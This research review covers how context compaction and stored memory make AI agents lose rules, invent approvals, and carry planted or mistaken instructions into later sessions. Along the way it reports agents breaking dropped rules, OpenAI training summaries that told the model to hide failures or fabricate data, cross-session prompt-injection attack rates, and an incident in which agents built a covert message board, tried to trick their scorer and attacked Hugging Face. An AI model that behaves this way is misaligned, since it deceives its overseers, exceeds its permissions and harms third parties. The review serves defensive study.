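Without any rule, the models took the actions it would prohibit in about half of the sessions, since most of the requests are ordinary office work. They never took them while the rule was visible, but compaction undid most of that effect. Chen adds that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the prohibited actions in 16 of 27 sessions (59%) after compaction and in only 10 of 27 (37%) with no rule. However, five of the seven models took them less often after compaction than with no rule.

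A further test with the model GLM-5.1 isolated the effect of the missing rule from other effects of compaction. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history wasn't the cause.

Whether compaction can remove a rule depends on where the rule sits in the context. When Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness kept word for word instead of summarizing, compaction did not increase violations. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool result.

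Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, and by 6 points for prohibitions that developers also train into the models' weights, such as the ban on disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that uses only widely shared prohibitions could therefore make compaction look harmless, even though the same agent loses its employer's rules.

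Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted. The summarizing model mattered more, but Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. A company that switches to a cheaper summarizer can still change how its agent behaves, even if it keeps the same acting model.

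The 30% figure doesn't carry over directly to deployed agents. The sessions were synthetic, and every one ended with a request to break the rule, so the figure is a rate per such request, not per ordinary session. Chen also used very short summaries, while a coding agent's handoff summary can run to thousands of words. In a test that lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Hostile text in the material an agent reads can make the loss of rules worse.

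### Rules lost over a long task

Salle and colleagues studied longer tasks with ordinary summaries. Agents in the OpenCode harness replicated machine-learning papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small language models.

Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest compaction threshold, 160,000 tokens, and 2 at the highest, 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one benchmark, replicating papers, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough context to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence about the effect.

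The program-rebuilding task came with three rules: don't copy the original program's source or binary, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the user's first message, and stayed in the context only if each summary restated them. The summary prompt included an instruction to state constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for the three rules. A human who labeled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the measured loss is probably a little low.

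The first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average. If every rule had the same chance *q* of being lost at each compaction, and no lost rule ever came back, then the expected number missing after *k* compactions would be

missing(*k*) = 3 × [1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*], with *q* = 0.92 / 3 ≈ 0.307

The table compares this prediction with the measurements.

| Summary | Rules missing, measured | Rules missing, predicted |
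|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The predicted loss by the third summary is greater than the measured loss by the tenth. At the tenth summary, the prediction has 0.08 rules remaining, while the real summaries still had 1.07.

This gap can arise if some rules are more likely to survive than others throughout a run. Fragile rules disappear early, leaving those the model tends to carry forward. For example, if half of the rules had a 58% chance of being lost at each compaction and the other half had a 3.3% chance, the average loss at the first compaction would be about 31%, as measured, but the number missing after ten would be 1.93 instead of 2.92. A tendency for summaries to keep all three rules or none can't explain the gap, because it makes individual runs vary more without changing the average number missing.

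GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and 80% of its summaries contained none of them. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 and never lost all three. An average of about one missing rule therefore doesn't describe any of the models well. Another possible reason for the slow decline is that a clear list of instructions in one summary gives the model something to copy into the next, although the experiment didn't test this.

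The mix of models also changes along the curve, which pushes the later figures up. A run contributes to the tenth measurement only if it had ten compactions. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 compactions per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The later averages therefore depend more on the two models that lose the most rules. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 can come from this change, without any single run losing that many more rules. The constant-rate formula wrongly assumes one loss rate for everything and the same runs throughout.

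### What survives in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions of people working with Claude Code. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a separate check found 81% of them in the next summary. A second judge, from a different developer, found 75.5%.

Requirements for the product, such as how a feature should behave, were missing 6.2% of the time. Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were missing 35.9% of the time, and limits on what the agent could touch were missing 36.8% of the time.

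The likely reason is that once the agent has built a required feature, it can reread the code on disk, whereas a rule such as "Don't touch the login page" produces no file. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it mustn't do. This would also explain why the benchmark scores held up, since they measure the finished work, and the agent could recover most of what it needed for that from its own files.

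When Salle and colleagues gave zero to runs that broke a rule, the average score fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below each task's average with no compaction to 0.28 below with 32 or more. Without this penalty, the average stayed roughly flat. Longer runs have more compactions and more opportunities to cheat, so this pattern doesn't show that compaction caused the cheating.

### Whether losing a rule leads to breaking it

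According to the study's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it. The appendix supports this for only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, usually within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10.

Most violations by the two OpenAI models came after a summary that lacked the rule. This is weak evidence that losing a rule causes violations, because nearly all of their summaries lacked rules. Salle and colleagues therefore took the runs with no violations before the first compaction and compared how often agents broke rules that were missing from the summary and rules that were restated in it. Before the next compaction or the end of the run, agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%)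 and a restated one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about a third of the time. In the recorded coding sessions, among constraints that came up again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that were missing and 26 of the 137 that survived. That difference could also be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that lost rules cause violations.

Chen found a much larger effect. Across five models, agents never broke the rule when it was in the compacted context, and broke it 38% of the time when it wasn't. The two results are compatible because the user in Chen's study always asks for the prohibited action. In the coding sessions, half of the missing constraints never became relevant again. An agent rebuilding a program may likewise have no reason to go online between compactions. The harm from losing a rule depends on how often the agent has a reason to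 do what the rule prohibited.

### Why estimates of survival differ

Wang and colleagues report that compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, compared with 81% in the recorded coding sessions. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Study | Text that the harness summarized | Rules still in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | Recorded Claude Code sessions | 81% |
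| Salle and colleagues | Program rebuilding, first summary | 69% |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding sessions with constraints from real GitHub issues | 28.6% at most |
| Wang and colleagues | The inbox experiment | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Stored conversations with an inserted constraint | 17% on average |

The studies count different kinds of instructions. Wang and colleagues count only instructions that limit how the agent carries out the task, and exclude the task's goal. In the recorded sessions, more than a third of the constraints were product requirements, which survive best. The working instructions and prohibitions in those sessions survived about 64% of the time, so counting only these closes about a quarter of the gap between the studies.

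Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the models. Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open-weight models, but also GPT-5.4-mini, which kept 98% of the constraints in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Two methods that don't write summaries, keeping only the last five turns and deleting individual words, preserved essentially none of the inserted constraints.

The test material was also unusually hard. Wang and colleagues added a constraint to the first user message and filled the rest of the context with about 100,000 tokens of other text. For ordinary chat, they did this by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summarizer might reasonably treat an instruction from the first of these as no longer in force, although the tests did state that it applied for the rest of the session. Constraints survived least often in this material. But joining conversations can't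 fully explain the losses, because constraints from GitHub issues also survived poorly, and each of those sessions was a single piece of work.

Rules survived more often when the history was shorter, about 90% of the time at 10,000 tokens on the tool-using conversations. Compacting early may still not preserve more rules overall. If each compaction kept a rule with 90% probability, independently of the others, the rule would survive ten compactions 35% of the time. gpt-oss-120b achieved about the same rate with a single compaction at 100,000 tokens on the same material, using the better of its two summary prompts.

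### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

A handoff summary can also contain a rule that was never in the history. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for two kinds of invented rule: restrictions, which add a requirement that doesn't exist, and authorizations, which describe an action as approved when it isn't. Each synthetic task had a permission ledger, kept outside the model, that recorded which actions were allowed, forbidden or in need of approval. After compaction, the agent received only its system prompt and its own summary.

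In one case, a summary listed "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" as the next step, although the ledger allowed publishing there without approval. In another, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary kept the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal.

These errors were uncommon. On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, and a false authorization in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. Both models are small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

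Chu tested whether such a sentence changes what the agent does by restoring the task to the moment of compaction and running the agent again, four times with the original summary and four times with the sentence replaced by neutral filler. The agent renamed the folder in two of the four runs with the false approval from Ben Mehta and in none of the runs with filler. But it renamed the folder in all four runs when Chu replaced an unrelated sentence instead, so a single case like this is weak evidence of an effect.

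For restrictions, the development tasks showed a large effect. The agent asked for unnecessary confirmation in 98% of runs with the original summaries and 59% with filler. Chu then fixed the analysis in writing and repeated the test on tasks the study hadn't used before. The agent asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 of 148 with filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.58). A follow-up that Chu planned after seeing this result gave 121 and 106 of 156 runs (*p* = 0.027), but the effect disappeared when Chu left out either of two groups of tasks. A later check, also planned in advance, again found no significant effect (*p* = 0.11). So there is good evidence that models sometimes invent restrictions, but not that deleting the sentence reliably changes what the agent does next.

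One reason may be that many of the restrictions on new tasks came from a misunderstanding. The agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, the system had refused, and the summary recorded the refusal as a general need for approval. Deleting the approval requirement from the summary still left the agent without the right destination. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, including the destination, the number of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation fell from 126 to 43 out of 148.

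False approvals are more dangerous because they can lead the agent to act. Across two combined sets of replays, replacing these approvals with filler reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120. There were none when the agent had the full history instead of a summary. Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results, and every case that improved came from one model and four task templates. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

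OpenAI has seen related behavior in models it was training. Its report *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries* is one of six on unexpected model behavior that it published together, according to Willison (2026). Chu says that models wrote instructions to themselves in their summaries, and that in one case the agent then followed invented restrictions from the earlier context. The instructions alone don't establish intent, though Willison writes that the models were deliberately subverting themselves.

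A second OpenAI report, *Encouraging deception in compaction summaries*, describes summaries containing instructions to hide failures or make up missing data without disclosing it. Chu reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's, and that OpenAI credits better grading during training with lowering the rate in later runs. Both models were still in training, so these figures don't show how often released agents write such instructions.

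Even a low rate per summary can matter in a long session. If each summary independently had a 2.15% chance of containing such an instruction, a session with ten compactions would have about a 20% chance of at least one. The real chance would be lower if the bad summaries were concentrated in a few runs, for the same reason that rules disappeared more slowly than the constant-rate formula predicted.

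### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking the summarizing model to preserve constraints isn't enough. The prompt in the program-rebuilding tests already asked for this. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at constraints, but constraint survival on the joined chat conversations stayed below 40%.

A more reliable approach is to exempt the rule from summarizing, as with Chen's system message. This works for rules a developer knows in advance. A user who says "never change the production database" halfway through a session usually can't edit the system message, so the harness would have to keep the user's messages word for word. In the program-rebuilding task, keeping the first user message would have preserved all three rules. But keeping user messages also keeps instructions the user has since withdrawn, and it misses rules that reached the agent through a file or stored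 memory.

### Putting rules back after compaction

The harness can also keep a separate list of rules and add it to the context after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

To find the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read only the user's messages and add constraints to a registry. The registry captured 90–95% of the constraints, and accuracy on questions that tested them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each question had two answer options, so 54% is close to guessing. Re-insertion looked less effective in the inbox experiment, where the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the instruction.

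In February 2026, the programmer charley-oai merged a change to Codex that removes old developer messages from the compacted history and adds current ones from the settings (*core*, 2026). This re-inserts the developer instructions without leaving an outdated one beside its replacement.

Re-inserted rules are still only text in the context. Chen found that a message falsely claiming the operator's authority led agents to ignore them in 17% of runs, and adding a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this only to 10%.

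### Keeping permissions outside the model

Re-inserting the user's rules doesn't remove an invented approval from the summary. For that, the harness needs its own ledger of approvals, including withdrawals. Chu tested this by adding the true state of the ledger to the summary. On the new tasks, agents completed 102 of 148 runs instead of 32, probably because they now knew which actions and destinations were allowed. But rule violations rose from 8 to 16. When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, adding the ledger reduced the number of runs with the unauthorized action only from 53 to 42 of 142, so agents may still act on a false statement when they also receive its correction.

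Preventing the error worked better than correcting it. Chu traced most of the invented restrictions in the development tasks to earlier reasoning in which the agent guessed that it might need approval. The system prompt contained a vague warning that approval was necessary for some actions. Chu replaced it with a sentence limiting approval to cases where the rules or the user's request call for it. In a test on new tasks that Chu had specified beforehand, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agent requested approvals that the ledger required about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only where someone has written down every approval requirement, because otherwise it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

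### Enforcing rules in the tools

If the email tool blocks each deletion until the user approves it through a separate button, an agent that loses the instruction still can't empty the inbox on its own. The tool must check the harness's own record of the approval, because if it relied on what the agent reported, it would accept a false approval from a summary.

The three program-rebuilding rules differ in how easily the harness can enforce them. It can enforce the ban on internet access by cutting the connection. This could have prevented all 26 violations that Salle and colleagues counted in their comparison of missing and restated rules, because every one broke this rule. The ban on copying is harder to enforce. The benchmark compared hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, to detect a copied program, but some agents got around this by extracting the original and encoding it in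 another form. The requirement to write an original implementation is harder still to enforce, because an agent can reproduce source code from its training data without downloading or copying anything. No tool call reveals this, so the harness has to keep the rule in the context and someone has to inspect the result.

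## What passes from one session to another

A rule or a false approval in a handoff summary stays within its own session unless something carries it into another one, which can happen whenever the two sessions are not isolated. Users often assume that nothing carries over, because a new session starts without the old conversation.

Session A is isolated from session B if nothing done in A changes what happens in B. For any two things *a* and *a′* that session A might do,

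P(*Y* | A does *a*) = P(*Y* | A does *a′*)

where *Y* is an outcome in B, such as its replies, its tool calls or its response time. This is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it means changing A and checking whether B changes. For example, a tester could put a rare, harmless word into A and search B's contexts for it. If the word never appears in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and the result covers only the activities the tester tried.

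Separate session identifiers don't establish isolation. An identifier selects a conversation history, but two sessions with different histories may still share a folder, a memory store or a database. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, separate these sources of text. In slightly simplified form, they write the context of a call as

*C* = *g*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

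where *I* is the developer's instructions, *H* the history of the current session, *p* information from persistent state, *q* the current input, and *g* the harness's method of combining them. Persistent state is anything that outlives a session and can affect a later one. Only *H* depends on the session identifier.

Information from session A must therefore survive the end of A and later enter session B's context to reach the model in B. It can pass between sessions this way even when every identifier is correct, though faulty identifiers can also mix up sessions.

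### A wrong note from Monday

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to sort invoices from a British supplier, which writes April 3 as 03/04. The agent saves a note to the user's memory: "This user's files put the day before the month." On Friday, the user starts a new session and asks for a payment reminder based on an American supplier's file, which gives the due date as 03/04, meaning March 4. The harness loads the note, so the agent reads the date as April 3 and sets the reminder 30 days late.

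If the harness had deleted the note on Monday evening, the first condition would have failed. If it had kept the note in a searchable store and Friday's agent hadn't searched there, the second would have failed. In either case, Monday's mistake would have had no effect on Friday's agent.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated high-stakes tasks. The agents first did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent could save a note about this. The experimenters then loaded the notes into new sessions with the high-stakes tasks, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

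Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. A model rated 599 of the notes and classified 93% as broader than what the user had said.

More careful notes would solve only part of the problem, because the agents still acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs when they received the original transcript instead of a note. The transcript contained the user's exact words, so the agents must have treated the permission as broader than it was when they acted.

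Notes can also make an agent too critical. After users complained about feedback that had missed their errors, Opus 4.7's notes led it to claim flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. All these figures come from tasks that the experimenters chose because the remembered preference didn't apply. They measure how strongly a misapplied memory can affect an agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

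### The channels between sessions

The table lists the main ways one session can affect another.

| Channel | Who can write | Who reads | Is reading automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored user memory | The agent, and often the user | Later sessions of the same user | Often |
| Project files and notes | Anyone with write access to the folder, including agents | Sessions working in the folder | Yes for files such as CLAUDE.md, no for most others |
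| Shared database or message board | Any person or agent with write access | Any person or agent with read access | Usually not |
| External website | Its owner, and sometimes the public | Any session that opens the page | No |
| Prompt cache | Any session that sends a prompt | The server, for sessions that share the cache | Yes |
| Training on logged sessions | The developer, using text from many sessions | Every session with the new model | Yes |

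Stored memories can strongly influence a model because the harness may tell the model to act on them. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) includes prompts for two memory systems, Mem0 and LangMem, that instruct the model to apply stored rules "unprompted". In the LangMem prompt, later memories also replace earlier ones that they contradict. This helps when a user changes their mind, but it also lets a wrong note replace an earlier, correct one.

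A project file can affect people who never spoke to the agent that wrote it. If an agent adds a mistaken instruction to a shared CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code will include it in every colleague's requests for that project. A change to a file can also affect an agent that never reads it. If Monday's agent changes a test script, Friday's agent may run the script and get different results.

Sessions that share information through a database or website may belong to different users or companies. One agent could post a wrong answer on a public forum, and a stranger's agent could find it in a search a year later. The second agent has to open the page, so the effect is less certain than with a file that the harness always loads.

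Prompt caches make responses faster without adding text to the context. If users share a cache, a fast response can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested providers for this kind of leak in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all users for at least one of the models tested.

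At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about these results, so the results don't describe current services. They do show why anyone who claims that sessions are isolated has to specify which outcome they mean. Sessions that share a cache can affect each other's response times but not each other's replies, because sharing a cache doesn't change the model's behavior.

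Earlier sessions can also affect later ones through training. Xu describes a common development cycle in which engineers log an agent's full runs, look for failures and sometimes train the model further on corrected versions of the runs. In terms of p(*y* | *c*, θ), this training changes the weights θ, so nothing from the earlier sessions has to appear in the context *c*.

### Instructions planted for a later session

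Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an agent will process, so that the agent does something its user didn't ask for. In the cross-session version that Xie and colleagues studied, the planted text remains after the session in which it arrived and affects a later one, when the attacker may no longer be present.

The experimenters built 486 test cases about shopping, travel and finance and ran them with five models. Each case began with a session in which the agent received the attack. The experimenters then ended that session, discarded its conversation, kept the files and memory, and started a new session with an ordinary request. The table shows average results.

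| Stage | Success rate | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stored the planted information | 77.4% | The agent refused |
| It entered the later context, if stored | 86.3% | The agent didn't search its memory |
| It had the attacker's intended effect, if it entered | 64.6% | The agent kept to its existing criteria |
| All three stages | 41.9% | |

The later context always included information from files that the harness loaded automatically, but it included information that the agent had to retrieve only about half of the time. A developer could therefore weaken these attacks by loading less automatically, but useful notes would also reach the agent less often.

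False facts were the most effective, succeeding in 73.6% of cases. Attempts to change the agent's actions succeeded in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in 6.8%. One likely reason is that a planted preference often conflicts with the user's request, whereas the agent may have nothing to check a false fact against.

An attack that plants information can succeed at similar rates against two models for different reasons. In the shopping tests, the attack succeeded in 34.6% of cases with GLM-5.1 and 28.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. GLM-5.1 stored the planted information in only 37.0% of cases but acted on it every time it entered the context. Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96.3% of cases but acted on it in only 39.6% of those where it entered the context.

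Xie and colleagues also tested four programs that screen text for attacks. The programs detected 0–14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 0.4–36.2% when the stored text reappeared. The rates in this study apply once an attacker has reached the agent, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

### Memories that become permissions

An agent's memory can also misstate what the agent is allowed to do, even when nobody is attacking it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested this with two models. A writer model kept a memory of a series of work sessions, and an executor model received only that memory and a request. A ledger hidden from both models recorded what the organization had authorized.

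In one case, an approver lets a buyer order up to $6,000 of lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record cannot grant permission, but the writer adds refreshments to what the buyer may order. When a request for $6,000 of refreshments arrives, the executor places the order.

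How the writer built the memory made a large difference. The table averages the results over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated after each session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
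| Structured records, updated after each session | 27.7% | 94.5% |

A writer that updates the memory receives only the previous version and the new material, so an early error can persist through every later update. Giving the writer the six most similar earlier messages didn't help, which suggests that writers often misread the new material. In other cases, the writer failed to save a change, such as the withdrawal of a permission, so the permission stayed in force.

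With structured records updated after each session, the memory wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, and the executor then acted in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the executor acted in 1 of 390 trials. This is strong evidence that the memory caused the actions. The 99% figure partly reflects the experiment's design, because the executor had no other evidence and the researchers had chosen executors that followed correct memories without error. An agent that can check with the approver might do better.

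An agent's own actions can also distort its memory. In another test, the researchers added a line to the history after each request to record what the executor had done. The writers created 171 permission records based only on these lines, compared with 4 when the lines were neutral. Legitimate actions ended up 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, while unauthorized actions rose by less than 3 points.

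### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each run had its own container, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal package service. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, that service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

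About 1,200 of the agents used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to trick the program that scored them. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

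The board met both conditions for passing information between sessions, because the service kept what the agents wrote and other agents brought it into their own contexts by reading it. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, a new agent with the same task found it, received the first agent's research, and then coordinated hundreds of others. None of this required a shared session identifier or conversation history, and no harness loaded the messages automatically.

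In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behavior to May. An agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after agents had compromised it. It then removed the shared login from new runs and blocked some of the ways agents had used the service, but by July 8 agents had created a new board.

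Removing the old board couldn't erase anything the model had learned from using it. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. These findings are consistent with the model having learned the habit in training and kept it in July, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the board.

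The counts are approximate because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models had fewer safeguards than the company's products. They might therefore behave differently in a product, but separate containers would still not isolate them if they shared a service that let them exchange messages.

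### Carrying state over or starting fresh

Ding and colleagues point out that carrying state from one session to the next lets agents avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular user or codebase, and improve without further training. If an agent spends 20 minutes discovering that a test suite needs an unusual setting, a one-line note could save more than 16 hours over the next 50 sessions. Carrying state also preserves restrictions. A user who says "never change the production database" on Monday probably expects the rule to apply on Tuesday.

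Starting fresh limits how far a mistake can spread. Monday's note about dates would have done no harm on Friday, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took unsafe actions on Liang and colleagues' tasks without memory. But even without memory, Sonnet 5 took unsafe actions in 33% of runs on one group of tasks. A fresh session also drops the database rule unless the user repeats it or the harness enforces it. Clearing the conversation and the stored memories doesn't guarantee isolation, because shared files, services and weights remain.

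The choice can vary with what the agent stores. Keeping the note about the test setting carries little risk, because the agent will soon find out if it's wrong. Permission to skip confirmation should normally end with the task, because the first sign of a mistake may be an irreversible payment. Restrictions should last longer, because forgetting one can allow serious harm, while keeping one too long usually just leads to an unnecessary question. But an agent that accumulates outdated restrictions can become useless.

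Ding and colleagues suggest judging each stored item by its authority, scope and source, and by whether someone can revise it or undo its effects. They also ask whether the item is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Monday's note has a genuine source but the wrong scope, because it should apply only to one supplier. Ding and colleagues also surveyed 435 works and found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or removing it.

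### Controls on stored state

A source label records who supplied a piece of information. The label can stop an accounting record from counting as an approval, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of what an authorized person said. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. The table compares this filter with three other changes to structured memory. The starting rates differ because the first two rows weight every request equally, while the last two weight the three fields equally.

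| Change | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter permissions by source | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Model extracts changes, ordinary code updates the memory | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Tell the writer to record only permissions from authorized approvers | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild from the full history after every three sessions | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

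The source filter blocked so much legitimate work partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The instruction to the writer worked well in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it roughly doubled unauthorized actions and caused more failed updates. Rebuilding gave the best results, although the writer needed up to three times as many input tokens. Its benefit can disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

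Write permissions limit what can enter memory. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), the user's words determine what kind of information the agent may store. If a user says "keep the signature settings in this document," the agent can save those settings as preferences, but a sentence in the document can't become a rule or a permission. This would block many planted instructions. It wouldn't have stopped the note about dates, which the agent wrote from its own observation, unless the harness also restricted what agents can save without being asked.

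A harness can also control which stored items enter the agent's context. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a system in which a model classifies each item and fixed code decides, based on that classification, how the agent may use it. Items that the code rejects never enter the context, so the agent doesn't have to ignore them. A wrong classification could still admit a harmful item or exclude a necessary rule.

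Expiry dates suit temporary permissions, such as approval to skip confirmation during one cleanup. They can't correct an item that was wrong from the start, and a 30-day limit would have left Monday's note active on Friday. Expiry can also be dangerous if the record of a withdrawal expires before the permission it canceled. If a permission lasts 90 days and the record of its withdrawal lasts 30, the permission could appear valid again for up to two months. The harness should therefore delete the permission when someone withdraws it, or keep the record of the withdrawal at least until the permission expires.

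Information is hard to delete because it spreads. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) explains that databases used for memory search often only mark an item as deleted and need a separate, resource-intensive step to remove it. If a developer has trained a model on the item, removing its influence from the weights requires specialized methods. Deleting Monday's note also wouldn't correct Friday's reminder, or any note that Friday's agent wrote because of it. To undo the mistake, someone would have to find everything that later sessions produced from Monday's note.

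## Which record a safety analysis should examine

To trace Friday's late reminder back to Monday's note, an investigator needs the logs of both sessions, the history of the note and the context in which the model read the date. Ding and colleagues describe a simpler check, in which an agent counts as behaving well if its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current tool calls. They argue that this check suits an agent that resets after every task but fails once stored state can shape or authorize the agent's next action. It can also fail within one long session, even if the agent has no stored memory.

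### The argument

1. What a model does in a call depends on the context of that call.
2. Whether the action breaks a rule or adds to a harm can depend on events outside that context.
3. The session's event log lists those events, but not which of them the model received in the call.
4. Neither the context nor the log is therefore enough to establish both what the agent did wrong and why.

An action depends on its context because, with the weights and settings fixed, only the context and chance affect the reply. However, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which a server kept cached keys and values from work that the harness had abandoned. These leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. So the text of a request is a complete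 record of the context only if the server has no such leftovers.

Whether an order breaks a spending limit can depend on events outside the context in which the model placed it. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $5,000 on equipment, and the agent places three $2,000 orders, each in a different context. The third order breaks the limit, but its context may contain no trace of the other two.

The log has all three orders and the limit. But an ordinary log doesn't record which parts of it the harness copied into each context.

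### Two agents with identical logs

Suppose two companies run the same model in the same harness, and a user at each types "never change the production database." Both agents, K and M, make 400 calls, compact their context once, and then delete a table from it. Every message, tool request and result is the same, so the event logs are identical. The only difference is that K's handoff summary kept the rule and M's left it out, and the logs don't include these summaries.

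| | Agent K (rule kept) | Agent M (rule missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model acted against a rule it had received | The model acted without the rule, after an earlier call left it out |
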